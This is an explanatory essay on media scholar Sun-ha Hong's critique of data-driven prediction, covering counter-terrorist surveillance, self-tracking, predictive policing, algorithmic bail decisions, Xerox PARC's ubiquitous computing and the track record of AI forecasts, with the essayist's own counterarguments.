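# Sun-ha Hong's critique of data-driven prediction and speculative AI futures

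## Sun-ha Hong's career and his book Technologies of Speculation

Sun-ha Hong is a media and technology scholar who writes about surveillance, artificial intelligence and the futures that technology companies promise. His best-known argument is that systems meant to predict people produce a great deal of guesswork, which security agencies, employers and courts then treat as fact. He made this argument in *Technologies of Speculation* (2020), a book about American counter-terrorism and wearable fitness devices, and has since turned to technologists' predictions about the course of history.

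Hong earned bachelor's degrees in media studies and classical studies in 2008 and a master's in media studies in 2010 at Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand, according to *Sun-ha Hong*, his faculty profile at Simon Fraser University. He completed a doctorate in communication at the University of Pennsylvania with the dissertation *Data Epistemologies / Surveillance and Uncertainty* (2016). He then held a Mellon postdoctoral fellowship in the humanities at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), taught at Simon Fraser in Canada, and joined the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill in July 2025. He has joint appointments there in communication and in data and information sciences, and is writing a second book, *Predictions Without Futures*, according to *Sun-ha Hong*, his profile at CITAP, one of the university's research centres. He draws mainly on critical data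 studies, which examines who collects data about whom and how this affects power, and on science and technology studies, which examines how societies and their science and technology shape each other.

### How speculation becomes fact

In a September 2016 talk at MIT, *Knowledge's Allure*, Hong described big data and surveillance as a "redistribution of authority, credibility and responsibility". The book keeps that emphasis. Its subject is datafication, which turns people's conduct, bodies and relations into recorded data that others then use to make judgements.

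Those who sell or run data systems promise that machines will record what happens without a human witness's bias or forgetfulness. Hong replies that somebody has to decide what to measure, so data are "always composed of choices" (Jamieson, 2021, *Technologies of Speculation: a School of Communication book talk*). For example, the daily target of 10,000 steps on many fitness trackers comes from a Japanese pedometer company's advertising campaign, as Burton (2020) notes in his review, *Sun-ha Hong, Technologies of Speculation*.

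Choices of this kind leave gaps. A wristband records movement and pulse but not why someone slept badly, and a phone log records the time of a call but not what the caller meant to do next. Analysts fill the gaps with correlations, proxies and assumptions about how certain kinds of people behave. The decisive step comes when an institution treats the resulting guess as fact. In his description of *Technologies of Speculation*, Hong calls such results "imperfect proxies through which my truth can be overruled". Someone who says that she slept well, or that she never meant to hurt anyone, then has to argue against a score or profile she cannot inspect.

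### Counter-terrorist surveillance

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had taken from the agency. In *Subjunctive and Interpassive “Knowing” in the Surveillance Society*, Hong (2015) disputed the usual account that the leaks turned an ignorant public into an informed one. He based this on a close reading of American press coverage from the first nine months of the affair, along with public statements by Snowden, President Obama and the NSA. Hong argues that online surveillance, unlike a police raid, is hard to perceive directly. For example, a web beacon, a transparent image one pixel wide that tracks visits to a page, is invisible unless the visitor reads the page's source code, and nobody can do that for every page. Learning that beacons exist therefore helps people less than it seems to. They now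 know that they will never find out whether an NSA agent has looked at their records, and they suspect that there are other programmes they know nothing about.

Hong uses the term "recessive objects" for such things, which promise to extend what people can know but end up creating doubt. His main example is the Snowden files. Burton reports that they were rumoured to contain between 50,000 and 200,000 documents. Ordinary readers learned about them gradually, through stories that journalists had selected and explained.

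Hong's evidence supports claims about public discussion better than claims about private belief. He read newspapers, magazines and speeches, and for the public's own reaction he relies on a Pew survey in which most Americans thought the law protected their privacy poorly. He notes that in most cases they did little more than delete cookies. This inaction fits his picture of people who cannot turn what they know into a judgement, but it fits equally well with people who have judged the danger to themselves to be small.

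Uncertainty also troubled the agencies, which responded with the "whole haystack" approach of collecting everything and searching it afterwards. Von Feldt (2022) explains in her review, *Sun-ha Hong, Technologies of Speculation*, that Hong thinks this blurred the boundaries between innocent and guilty and between domestic and foreign. The agencies were looking for the "lone wolf", an attacker without an organisation, who leaves few of the contacts and messages that surveillance is good at catching. Hong argues that, without reliable signs to look for, the searchers fall back on older ideas of what an enemy looks like.

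His symbol for this is "Mohammed Badguy", which he also used in *The Limits of Knowledge in a Data-Driven Society*, a talk for the Center for Media at Risk. The name is a software placeholder, so somebody chose a Muslim name for the suspect before the system held any data on one. That is good evidence of prejudice among the people who made or used the software, but one would need figures on whom the system flagged to show that its output carried the same prejudice.

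Sting operations give Hong a clearer example because the prediction helps produce its own evidence. Jamieson recounts the case of Sami Osmakac, a suspected potential terrorist. An undercover FBI agent contacted him, paid for his weapons, trained him to use them and encouraged him. Osmakac was arrested for conduct the agent had helped bring about, and nobody can observe what he would have done without the agent. In *The futures of anticipatory reason*, Hong and Szpunar (2019) describe the future in such cases as an "epistemic black market", a zone where officials can circulate claims that would otherwise be hard to justify. They find that this looseness often has a conservative effect, since it confirms and expands existing forms of state control.

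The book identifies three habits of reasoning, which the CUNY Graduate Center's *Book Review* summarizes. Subjunctivity is acting as if an unproven threat were real. Interpassivity is leaving the belief to someone or something else, so that an officer can act on a rumour or a machine's output without vouching for it. Zero-degree risk is using probabilities and equations to justify a campaign to prevent every attack. A police department can then defend its counter-terrorism budget by pointing to attacks that might have happened, and no one could use figures to show that the budget was too large.

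### Self-tracking

The book's other case is self-tracking, in which people put themselves under surveillance. Gary Wolf and Kevin Kelly, two *Wired* magazine editors, founded the Quantified Self movement in 2007 for enthusiasts who measure everything from their sleep to their friendships. For *Data's Intimacy* (2016), the article behind the self-tracking chapters, Hong observed meetings in New York, Philadelphia and San Francisco, interviewed members and analysed more than fifty products, some of which he tried himself. He also read coverage of self-tracking in nine American publications.

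Many members gave him a reasonable motive. Medical advice describes averages, and they wanted to know how caffeine or fish oil affected them in particular. The devices offer an answer by sensing what the wearer cannot. Beddit, a thin strip that lies under the bedsheet, records movement, heart rate and breathing overnight, and in the morning an app shows a sleep score out of a hundred. Thync, a headband that Hong tried at a Quantified Self conference in 2015, sends electrical pulses into the head to energise or calm the wearer. He felt stinging bursts and a general tension, but admits that this proved nothing either way, because the device is supposed to work below conscious experience.

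Hong calls the promise that machines will know us better than we know ourselves "data's intimacy". He uses "data-sense" for the gradual merging of human and machine perception that enthusiasts expect to follow. In his view, the drawback is that the wearer's own experience loses authority. Burton gives an everyday example of this conflict, in which someone feels rested but their smartwatch data indicate that they slept terribly.

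Which of the two is right matters little in the bedroom, but it matters more once the data reach other people. Jamieson reports Hong's point that Fitbit, the maker of a popular tracking wristband, had begun to pass users' data to insurance companies. Hong's essay *Control Creep* describes how such data have been used in legal cases. In 2014 a law firm in Calgary used a client's Fitbit data to support her injury claim, since the data would help show that she had become less active. In a later case, a woman in Pennsylvania said that she had been sexually assaulted, but the police argued that her Fitbit data suggested otherwise and charged her with false reporting. Hong also cites academic research and a class action lawsuit that allege high rates of error in Fitbit data. He uses the term "control creep" for the way a technology sold for one purpose spreads to others. The cases show that this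 happens, but they are too few to show how often the data mislead a court.

### Honeymoon objectivity and the limits of transparency

Hong attributes the lasting faith in such systems to what he calls honeymoon objectivity, the recurring hope that a new technology will at last turn human uncertainty into impersonal fact. After each disappointment, people transfer this hope to the next product. Du (2021) notes in her review, *Sun-ha Hong, Technologies of Speculation*, that the book's first chapter opens with the rise and fall of a sleep tracker by the entrepreneur James Proud. Hong argues that by the time such a device fails, the lofty goals attached to it have already attracted money and public enthusiasm.

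This account plausibly explains why failure does so little damage to the general project, but it doesn't help predict which instruments will fail. The clinical thermometer also replaced a human impression, from a hand on the forehead, with an impersonal number, and people were right to trust the number.

Hong doubts that openness can fix hidden and unreliable systems, partly because it leaves the work of understanding them to people who have no time for it. Du repeats a figure from the book's discussion: if Americans used their working hours to read the privacy policy of every website they visit, the cost in salaries could reach $781 billion a year. In *Why Transparency Won't Save Us*, Hong turns to the public's lack of power over companies. In August 2020, Facebook users reported a group called the Kenosha Guard more than 400 times for inciting violence, and the company did nothing until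 an armed man had travelled to Kenosha, Wisconsin, and killed two protesters. Facebook had the information, but the users had no means of making it act. Hong therefore agrees with the journalism scholar Michael Schudson that transparency is a "secondary or procedural morality", a tool that depends on other means for its effect, and he looks to legal, political and economic pressure to provide them.

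Other scholars share the doubt. *Seeing without knowing*, an article in the journal *New Media & Society*, describes ten limitations of using transparency to hold algorithms to account, and Kemper and Kolkman (2018), in *Transparent to whom?*, argue that accountability needs a critical audience. Still, one of Hong's examples suggests that transparency is more effective than his title implies. When researchers at New York University built a public database of the advertisements on Facebook, the company threatened to sue them, which it would have had little reason to do if disclosure had no effect.

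### The missing comparison with human judgement

Reviewers liked how the book pairs spy agencies with wristbands. The CUNY Graduate Center's reviewer saw "remarkable commonalities" between the two, and Du thought the Snowden story made the book more readable. The complaints were mild. Burton observed that the writing moves back and forth among its concepts without a clear progression, though he thought the style suited the subject. Du remarked that the word "speculation" already reveals Hong's standpoint, and found him reluctant to praise datafication. The CUNY reviewer had hoped for help with computational text analysis and found few, if any, new methods, but gained a sharper sense of the moral stakes.

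None of them presses the argument at its weakest point. Showing that a data system is uncertain does not show that it is worse than the judgement it replaces. Detectives, doctors and hiring managers also guess, and prejudice fills the gaps in their knowledge. If a system errs in one case out of five and the people it replaces err in one out of three, the system may be an improvement even if every fault Hong describes is real. Kemper and Kolkman write that we defer to algorithms because machines "have earned a reputation of outperforming us". Perhaps the reputation is inflated, but finding out requires a comparison, which close reading of press coverage and promotional talk cannot supply.

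One case in *Control Creep* counts against the book's warning about data contradicting a person's own account. In 2015 a Connecticut man told the police that a masked intruder had murdered his wife. Detectives charged the man himself, partly because of data from her Fitbit and other devices, such as the house alarm. The data contradicted his account, and few readers would want the police to have ignored it.

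Hong's reply in *Data's Intimacy* is that he is studying who acquires the authority to tell the truth about a person, not whether particular technologies succeed or fail. In the conclusion to *Technologies of Speculation* he adds that accuracy and efficiency cannot settle the ethical questions, because these are technology's own tests of its legitimacy. That seems right for some questions. For example, whether an insurer should base premiums on sleep scores depends on more than how accurate the scores are. But Hong cannot set accuracy aside entirely, because he relies on it when he brings up Fitbit's error rates.

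Hong's suspicion of prediction is easiest to defend when the thing predicted is very rare. Suppose that 300 would-be attackers live in a country of 300 million, and that a system flags 99% of them and 1% of everybody else. It will flag 297 attackers and about three million innocent people, so roughly one flagged person in 10,000 is dangerous. An officer relying on a hunch is looking for equally rare attackers, probably with a less accurate test. The rarity of attackers is therefore an argument against pre-emptive suspicion in general, and it applies to data systems in particular only because they make it easy to suspect everyone at once.

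Hong objects that machines, and the people behind them, increasingly hold truths about him that he has no way to question. By contrast, a defendant's lawyer can ask a detective for his reasons, and a patient can argue with her doctor. Hong's objection stands even if the machines are right more often than the people they replace, because error rates don't measure the loss of this ability to question. His later work builds on this objection and treats prediction as a transfer of discretion, the everyday ability to define one's own situation and act on that definition.

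## Prediction as a transfer of decision-making power

Hong argues in *Prediction as Extraction of Discretion* that prediction is primarily a social arrangement that moves discretion from some people to others, and only secondarily a way of knowing what will happen. He presented the paper at a 2022 computing conference on fairness and accountability and published it in the journal *Big Data & Society* in 2023.

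Discretion here covers more than the official powers of a judge or police officer. A warehouse worker uses it when she decides to rest her back for a minute, and a teenager uses it when he stands on a corner because his friends are there. They lose some of it if a forecast lets a manager treat the pause as idleness or an officer treat the corner as a crime hotspot.

Hong calls the manager and the officer clients of prediction, and the worker and the teenager its targets. He describes prediction as a "relational grammar" that governs how much discretion each of them has. The metaphor suggests fixed roles, like subject and object in a sentence: the client judges and the target has to answer, whether in a warehouse or on a street. The argument has four steps:

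1. Decisions about people depend on somebody's definition of the situation, such as whether a pause is rest or idleness.
2. New methods of producing knowledge change whose definition counts. Hong sees a long history of such methods redistributing the power to decide.
3. Clients choose what a predictive system measures and how to act on its results, so the redistribution favours them.
4. Making people more predictable for the client therefore often makes life more unpredictable for the target.

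The argument depends most on its third step, which does not hold for every prediction. A patient who looks up her own risk of a stroke is both client and target, and the forecast may give her more control over her life. Hong's thesis fits best where one party runs the system and another has to live with the results, as in policing and work, the two domains he chose.

In *The Moralisation of Predictivity in the Age of Data-Driven Surveillance*, Hong (2020) describes how institutions that hesitate to adopt predictive technology look negligent, while ordinary people have to learn to live in ways that machines can read. The legal scholars Matsumi and Solove make a related argument in *The Prediction Society*. According to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, they hold that calculated forecasts shift control over people's futures to those who develop or deploy the forecasts.

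### What the police measure

Hong argues that in policing, existing interests determine what the authorities measure and what they persistently leave unmeasured. Fieldwork by the sociologist Sarah Brayne offers a way to check this. *Big Data Surveillance* (Brayne, 2017) reports on her two and a half years with the Los Angeles Police Department, during which she interviewed and observed 75 people.

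Under Operation LASER, a programme that began in 2011, one division ranked "chronic offenders" by points. A violent criminal history, a known gang affiliation, a prior arrest with a handgun, and parole or probation each added five points, and every contact with the police added one. Five stops therefore counted as much as a violent history. When Brayne asked an officer why he stopped people with high scores, he gave the examples of jaywalking one day and a missing turn signal the next, which together added two points. A high score made further stops more likely, and each stop raised the score. One captain called such methods "just math", and officers told Brayne that the division had adopted the points partly to comply with rules against targeting people by race.

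A similar loop can affect places. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) models a precinct with one officer and two regions. Each day the officer chooses a region by tossing a coin weighted by the incidents on record, then records any incident he sees there. Ideally, each region would receive police in proportion to its crime.

Suppose the officer has an 11% chance of seeing an incident on a day in A and a 10% chance on a day in B, and only the incidents he sees enter the record. He should then spend about 52% of his days in A. But if he starts by dividing his time equally, about 52% of the new entries come from A, so he goes there more often, and an even larger share of later entries comes from A. Eventually he will spend nearly all his days there, although A's crime rate is only a tenth higher.

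Reports from residents weaken this loop because they don't depend on where officers are, but they don't remove it, because people who distrust the police report fewer crimes, as Brayne points out. She cites estimates that the share of crimes that go unreported ranges from less than 17% to over 68%, depending on the offence.

The department also left some of its own conduct unmeasured. Every patrol unit had a device that could report its location every five seconds, but the devices stayed off because the officers' union representatives objected. The residents on the points list had no comparable organisation to object on their behalf. This strongly supports Hong's claim about whose interests govern measurement.

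The word "extraction" fits Brayne's findings less well. She considers the points system largely a "quantified recapitulation" of older practice. The police had chosen whom to stop long before LASER, so residents had little say for the software to take away. Some of the discretion it could take away belonged to patrol officers, who insisted they already knew where the crime was. Brayne thinks many feared the software would devalue their experience. But they still decided what to do when they reached an area the software had marked.

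In a *Social Problems* study of police and courts, Brayne and Christin conclude that predictive technologies move discretion to less visible, and therefore less accountable, parts of an organisation. In Los Angeles, for example, someone decided that a gang affiliation was worth five points and a police stop was worth one. A resident can argue with the officer who stops her but is unlikely to meet the person who chose those numbers.

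The data the police sought on people they had never stopped supports Hong's thesis more firmly. Brayne's respondents were working on adding customers' names, addresses and phone numbers from two pizza chains. This would be a clear case of control creep. In his essay on control creep, Hong rejects the idea that people trade privacy for convenience, because the other party keeps finding new uses for the data afterward. Someone who gives a pizza shop her address cannot weigh the risk that it will reach a police database.

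### Predictable costs and unpredictable hours

Hong treats productivity prediction as the latest form of an old practice, in which employers take discretion from workers to get more labour out of them. An employer buys an hour of a worker's time, but how much work gets done depends partly on the worker's own judgement of pace and method. In the late nineteenth century, the American engineer Frederick Taylor tried to move that judgement to managers by timing each task with a stopwatch. OnLabor's *How Surveillance Capitalism Disempowers the Working Class* cites Harry Braverman and Samuel Bowles for the broader claim that firms have introduced technology expressly to cut labour costs by constraining workers' discretion.

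A forecast can move uncertainty from one party to another, as in this invented example. Ana works fixed shifts in a café, 30 hours a week at $15 an hour, so she earns $450 every week. On slow days the owner pays her even when there is little to do. The owner then buys software that forecasts the next day's trade and assigns shifts the evening before. Wages now stay close to a quarter of sales, however slow the week. Ana's weekly hours vary between 18 and 36, and her pay between $270 and $540. She gives up an evening class because the software might assign her a shift on any evening.

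Even a perfectly accurate forecast would leave Ana no better off, because its accuracy lets the owner stop paying for quiet hours. But this result also depends heavily on the employer's power to change her hours at will. If the law required two weeks' notice of shifts, or pay for late changes, Ana could plan her evenings even if the owner used the same software. This is compatible with Hong's account, which concerns the relation between client and target more than the technology.

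An essay in Overland, an Australian magazine, extends Hong's argument, contending that whoever imposes such systems cares less about their output than about disempowering people. That seems too strong, because the café's owner may want only a lower wage bill, though Ana loses her evenings either way.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Limiting decision-makers' discretion can also protect the people they judge. Human decision-makers are often biased and inconsistent, so a judge's or manager's discretion may harm a defendant or job applicant. American bail hearings, in which a judge decides whether a defendant goes home before trial, allow a comparison between human decisions and data-driven predictions, which *Technologies of Speculation* lacked.

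In 2018, Kleinberg and colleagues showed that an algorithm could substantially outperform a bail judge working alone. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025) examines what happens when the judge sees an algorithm's advice and may overrule it. The study covers a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. According to an NBER summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), judges there overruled the advice for 12% of the low-risk defendants whom the algorithm would have released and 54% of the high-risk defendants whom it would have detained.

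A judge may overrule the algorithm simply because she wants to release more people, which is not a forecasting error. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 defendants out of 100, they asked what would have happened if the city had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores instead. Their measure is

Δ = M(judge) − M(algorithm),

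where M is the share of released defendants who miss a court date or get arrested for a new crime before trial. A positive Δ means that the judge's discretion made decisions less accurate.

Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The researchers therefore relied on the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would detain, so the researchers could compare misconduct across judges to estimate the risk of the whole group, including those in jail.

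They found that the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin when they overrode it. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm, apparently because they used information it lacked and used it well. In a survey, the weaker judges placed more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the stronger ones considered mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant, already on pretrial release, was charged with a serious violent offence.

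The judges' poor performance is hard to attribute to biased arrest data. A defender of Hong could argue that the algorithm's success partly reflects where officers patrol, since arrests measure police activity as well as crime. But the researchers got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, which depend much less on patrols.

### What accuracy leaves open

Hong could better answer by pointing to the limits of the comparison. Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate fixed, which sets aside the question of how many people the city should jail. Somebody chose the score at which the algorithm recommends detention, and the researchers treat this threshold as the designer's preference. With a stricter threshold, the algorithm would recommend jail for more people, but the accuracy of each person's score wouldn't change.

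Bail also suits the comparison unusually well because the law gives judges a single aim, to minimise misconduct before trial. Angelova and colleagues note that judges may pursue several aims in sentencing, which makes their discretion much harder to evaluate. A judge who shortens a sentence out of mercy has not necessarily made a bad forecast. In 2025 the Minneapolis Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, described the choice to set money bail as "at its heart, a prediction". That may be a fair reading of bail law, but legislators first had to decide that bail should depend on the risk of misconduct.

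Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) also treat the choice of what to predict as central in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They examine systems that use machine learning to predict an individual's future and then make decisions about that person. They compiled 47 applications from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and checked eight influential ones for seven common flaws. One flaw is a mismatch between what an institution cares about and what it can measure. For instance, Optum's ImpactPro used predicted healthcare costs as a proxy for medical need when selecting patients for extra care. Patients with poor access to care may cost little even when they are very ill, so even a perfect forecast of costs would miss some of those who need help most.

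Another flaw is that people have no effective way to contest a decision. In the Netherlands, an algorithm for detecting welfare fraud wrongly flagged 30,000 parents, many because of incorrect data, and they had no recourse. Hong's objection to judgements that their targets cannot question applies fully here, as does the ordinary objection that the algorithm was inaccurate.

In the final version of *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues test predictive systems against their developers' own promises of accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and argue that such systems "fail on [their] own terms". A developer could in principle answer this criticism by building a better system. Hong's objection would remain, because an accurate, fair and efficient system could still concentrate decisions in the client's hands.

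Hong's theory could also explain why institutions keep buying tools that predict badly, since the tools still give them more discretion. Vendor marketing is another plausible reason. Brayne saw software representatives at trade conferences demonstrate a military use of their product and then ask the police whether they would like something similar. Police departments may also adopt such tools because other organisations have done so.

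Wang and colleagues want people to treat each of these systems as illegitimate unless its developer shows how it avoids the flaws. But if a city drops its bail algorithm, the decision goes back to judges, and most judges in the bail study predicted misconduct less well than the algorithm did. The city would need to weigh that loss of accuracy against its reasons for distrusting the tool.

Other research on bail supports Hong's view that predictions license decisions as well as inform them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases in which judges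 did and did not receive algorithmic recommendations. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, perhaps because, as Albright suggests, they reduced the judges' liability for mistakes.

Here, however, the effect was the opposite of extraction. The recommendation let judges be lenient with less risk of blame, and a defendant who waits for trial at home has far more of the everyday discretion Hong describes than one who waits in jail.

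## Why Hong thinks technological predictions repeat the same future

Hong criticises police and workplace systems that make forecasts about particular people, and he is just as suspicious of forecasts about history, such as the claim that machines will soon match human intelligence. He links the two in ESC's *Predictions Without Futures / Of Cosmograms and Clockwork* (2024), which announces a talk at the University of Michigan. Vendors claim that data can reveal a crime or an emotion in advance, and futurists treat history as "an extrapolation of known technological advancements". Hong thinks both help to rule out any political future except a continuation of the present.

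### Borrowing from the future

Hong's article *Predictions Without Futures* (*History and Theory*, 2022) criticizes the technofuture, a publicly shared picture of the future in which technological change is the main force in history. Hong argues that modern societies valued an open future that people could shape by planning, and that they now entrust the planning to technology. Social problems then look like problems of calculation and control. No system achieves the promised control, which remains "an eternally deferred and recycled horizon".

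Hong uses the idea of a cosmogram to explain why the delays don't discredit the picture. The term comes from the historian John Tresch, who uses it for a shared picture of the world that relates facts to values and helps people reach agreement. A single failed test cannot refute a cosmogram the way it might refute a theory. In passages quoted in *Prediction as a way of foreclosing the future* (Benzon, 2022), Hong writes that a forecast of intelligent robots by a certain year renews familiar beliefs about technology while leaving room for many definitions of intelligence and of robots. An investor and a government minister can thus agree that the robots are coming without agreeing on what would count as an intelligent robot.

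Hong concludes that such predictions matter because they "borrow legitimacy and plausibility from the future" to justify what people do now. One of his examples is Elon Musk's claim that Neuralink, his brain-implant company, could make speech unnecessary within five to ten years. Hong reads this as a traditional performance from which we can learn little about what will happen in ten years. He also reuses the phrase "epistemic black market", which he and Szpunar had applied to officials' claims about counter-terrorism. He argues that people who sell technology escape the usual tests of whether a product works, or whether anyone should build it, by placing the proof in the near future.

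Suppose a city council cancels a tram line because it expects driverless buses by 2030. If the buses don't arrive by then, the city has still lost the tram line because of the forecast, and the manufacturer can name a new date.

This account is hard to disprove. Hong allows that people may perform the ritual "knowingly or not", so it covers both a sincere engineer who gets a date wrong and a promoter who never cared about the date. It also covers predictions that come true, since they too could have attracted money beforehand. Hong describes something predictions often do, but gives no way to tell which ones deserve belief.

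### The same office and the same kitchen

Hong's detailed evidence for repetition is in *Technofutures in Stasis* (2021), which draws on the papers of Mark Weiser, chief technologist at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). In the 1990s Weiser promoted "ubiquitous computing", a future of connected machines so unobtrusive that people would forget they were using them. In 1990 he applied for a grant from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and ended his schedule with "December, 1993. This work ends, the future begins." He won the grant, and a new proposal in 1994 ended with the same promise, now dated December 31, 1997.

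Before Weiser died in 1999, his project brought only one device to market, an electronic whiteboard called the Liveboard. The project's influence came from articles, talks and television appearances. Even insiders were unsure what the project was. After a 1993 workshop, one PARC employee wrote that much of what people had suggested could be done without ubiquitous computing, while another was happy to let it "be all things to all people". Hong argues that this vagueness helped the project because people with different interests could support the same future.

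Hong compares the public to people in a waiting room who all crowd around the keyhole to look at the wonderful future next door. They pay little attention to the problems in their own room because the future will supposedly solve them.

Hong thinks technological predictions present a narrow and oddly familiar future. In 1992 the *Palo Alto Weekly*, a local newspaper, described a day in the life of Kris, an office worker of the twenty-first century. The lift greets Kris by name, takes her to the right floor and displays a message from a colleague who wants her project analysis. Kris's machines speed up her emails and meetings, but she has just as many of them, and the story leaves out who else might use the record of her movements. Hong traces this narrowness partly to PARC's habit of testing inventions on its own staff. The researchers worked in an office, so they solved office problems,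 such as how to know when the coffee was ready, the subject of one experiment.

In *Same Old*, an essay for the magazine *Real Life*, Hong discusses the office and the kitchen together. *The Jetsons*, an American cartoon that began in 1962, is set in 2062. George Jetson commutes by flying car to a job that takes two or three hours a week. A robot maid does most of the housework, but his wife Jane is still a housewife and serves the drinks when he comes home.

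The robot vacuum cleaner has a longer history. A French postcard from 1899 depicts the year 2000, with a wheeled machine scrubbing the floor while a uniformed maid watches. In the 1920s, Hoover devised a "smart" vacuum cleaner that required a woman to breathe into a mask as she worked, so that she could learn from the volume of carbon dioxide how to clean more efficiently. A 1960s advertisement for the Honeywell Kitchen Computer read "If she can only cook as well as Honeywell can compute". The machines differ, but in each case a woman is still responsible for the house.

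These examples show what the pictures contain, but they are weaker evidence for the more important part of Hong's thesis, that the pictures keep people in their roles. Far more American women have paid jobs now than in 1962, so *The Jetsons* did not stop that change. The cartoon was also a comedy, and its makers advertised how familiar its way of life was. Hong chose his cases because they repeat, so a reader would need a broader sample to know how many imagined futures changed the family or the office.

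The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan, whom Hong cites, offers better evidence about the effects of technology. She found that household appliances did not necessarily reduce the hours American women spent on housework in the early twentieth century. The machines often replaced paid servants, so an affluent housewife who had done no laundry might start doing some. Expectations also rose, especially for childcare. Cowan's work supports Hong's view that a new device can leave the division of labour intact, although she studied machines that people bought and used, not promises about future ones.

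Weiser's technical predictions were more accurate than the repeated dates suggest. In a 1997 television programme, he wrote on the Liveboard while colleagues edited the same page from tablets and a remote participant joined by video, as people now do in ordinary meetings. Hong acknowledges that such research eventually led to many inventions. But invisible computers did not "put human beings first", as Weiser had hoped they would. In Hong's view, companies built smart devices mainly to collect data for advertisers and data brokers.

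### What Marvin Minsky predicted

Hong also finds deferred promises in the early history of AI. He writes that Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, "loudly proclaimed the arrival of truly intelligent machines by the 1970s". The best-known evidence for such a claim is a *Life* magazine article by Darrach (1970), *Shaky, the first electronic person*. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in "three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average person, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Other researchers told Darrach that 15 years was more likely.

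Minsky denied saying it. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, reports that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal when the article appeared and later called the quotation "made up". The article has other problems. Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald", misspelt Shakey's name, and described the robot as nearly ready to explore the moon, although it could barely travel down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or out of context.

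Nobody can now establish what Minsky told Darrach, but his undisputed forecasts were bold. In 1961 he said that machines might surpass human general intelligence "within our lifetime", and in 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good more clearly postponed his forecast. In 1962 he guessed that machines would set off an explosion in science in 1978, but by 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years.

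Others were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, but 42% thought it would take more than 50. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. When enthusiasm returned in the early 1980s, it centred on commercial programs for narrow tasks. This history fits poorly with Hong's claim that technofutures become more entrenched the longer they go unfulfilled. Disappointment made AI researchers more careful for at least a decade. It also cost them funding. After a critical report, the British government ended its support for AI research at all but two universities.

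### Forecasts with dates and scores

Hong could reply that the careful researchers did not shape public expectations. His claim that the significance of predictions "does not depend on their accurate fulfillment" is most persuasive for a sales pitch or a manifesto, and less so for a forecasting tournament, where participants assign probabilities to dated events and the organisers later check the results.

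The Forecasting Research Institute held such a tournament between June and October 2022. According to its summary of *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and others were "superforecasters", people with proven records of accurate prediction. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities below, which the two groups assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

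| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected too little. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, can penalize such errors heavily. It is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. On the Olympiad question, a superforecaster who said 2.3% would score (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, and an expert who said 8.6% would score about 0.84. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would score 0.25.

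The four results are not independent, because they all reflect the same general progress in AI. But other forecasts from the period also underestimated that progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest in which the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt asked professional forecasters about MATH and MMLU. They underestimated progress, and did so again in his follow-up contest for 2023. In mid-2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, experts in another survey thought that AI was still years from writing a high-school history essay.

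Forecasters can also overestimate a technology's progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts' median forecast was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hong's description of a future that keeps failing to arrive fits carbon removal much better than recent AI.

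He might object that an exam score is a modest thing to predict. Technofutures are about transformation, and a system can win a gold medal in mathematics without transforming work or politics. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also point out that no one can yet score forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. They add that skill at short, well-defined questions may not carry over to forecasting AGI. Their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, was drafted mainly by language models and checked by researchers.

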